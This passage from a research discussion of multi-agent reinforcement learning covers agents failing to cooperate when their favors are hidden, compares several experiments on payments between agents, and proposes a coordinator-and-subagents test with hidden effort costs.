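Agents may fail to cooperate even when they have no conflict of interest, if they can't see how they help one another. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a game in which two agents each earn a small reward for opening their own door and a larger one if both doors open. They share one key, so the first to use it has to drop it for the other. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

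Agents gain nothing by keeping the key, yet those trained with any of the first learning algorithms tested opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Telling the agents whether they held the key or had opened their door didn't help. One of the simpler types of agent did much better when it could also see its own previous action, and a correction to its learning rule then made its success more reliable.

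The agents in this game didn't pay each other, but the game suggests a limit on payments. An agent can't reward a favor it doesn't know about. Sharing the reward isn't enough either, because both agents already receive the larger reward when both doors open.

The experiments with payments mostly avoid this difficulty by making actions visible:

| Experiment | Who pays | What determines the payment | Do payments balance? | What limits the payer? |
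|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues, random projects | A principal, from its own reward | The outcome of a hidden action | Yes | Only its own interest |
| Ivanov and colleagues, Coin Game | An outside principal | Visible actions | No, they are a subsidy | A mild preference for paying less |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | The agents | Visible states and actions | Yes | A maximum set by the researchers |
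| Yang and colleagues | The agents | Visible actions | Not necessarily | A charge for paying |
| Lu and colleagues | The agent that wants help | Help that the contract enforces | Yes | The coins it holds |
| Tewolde and colleagues | The agents | Visible actions | Yes | Not the game's own payoffs |

None of these experiments combines hidden effort, private costs and a payer with a limited budget. The experiment with random projects has hidden effort, but it has only one agent, and the principal learns that agent's values through training. The agents that trade coins have a strict budget, but none of their effort is hidden. No experiment requires the payer to persuade an agent to reveal what its work costs.

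The two-subagent team could be such a test. The coordinator would see only whether the report succeeded, and would have 100 to spend after a success and nothing after a failure. Each subagent's effort would cost 10 or 30, and only that subagent would know which. If the other subagent works, a subagent with a cost of 10 needs a quarter of the report's value to work too, and one with a cost of 30 needs three-quarters. The coordinator would therefore have to learn when to leave a high-cost subagent idle, as well as how much to pay the others. Comparing these coordinators with a second group that could give instructions but no payments would show how much of any improvement came from the transfers.
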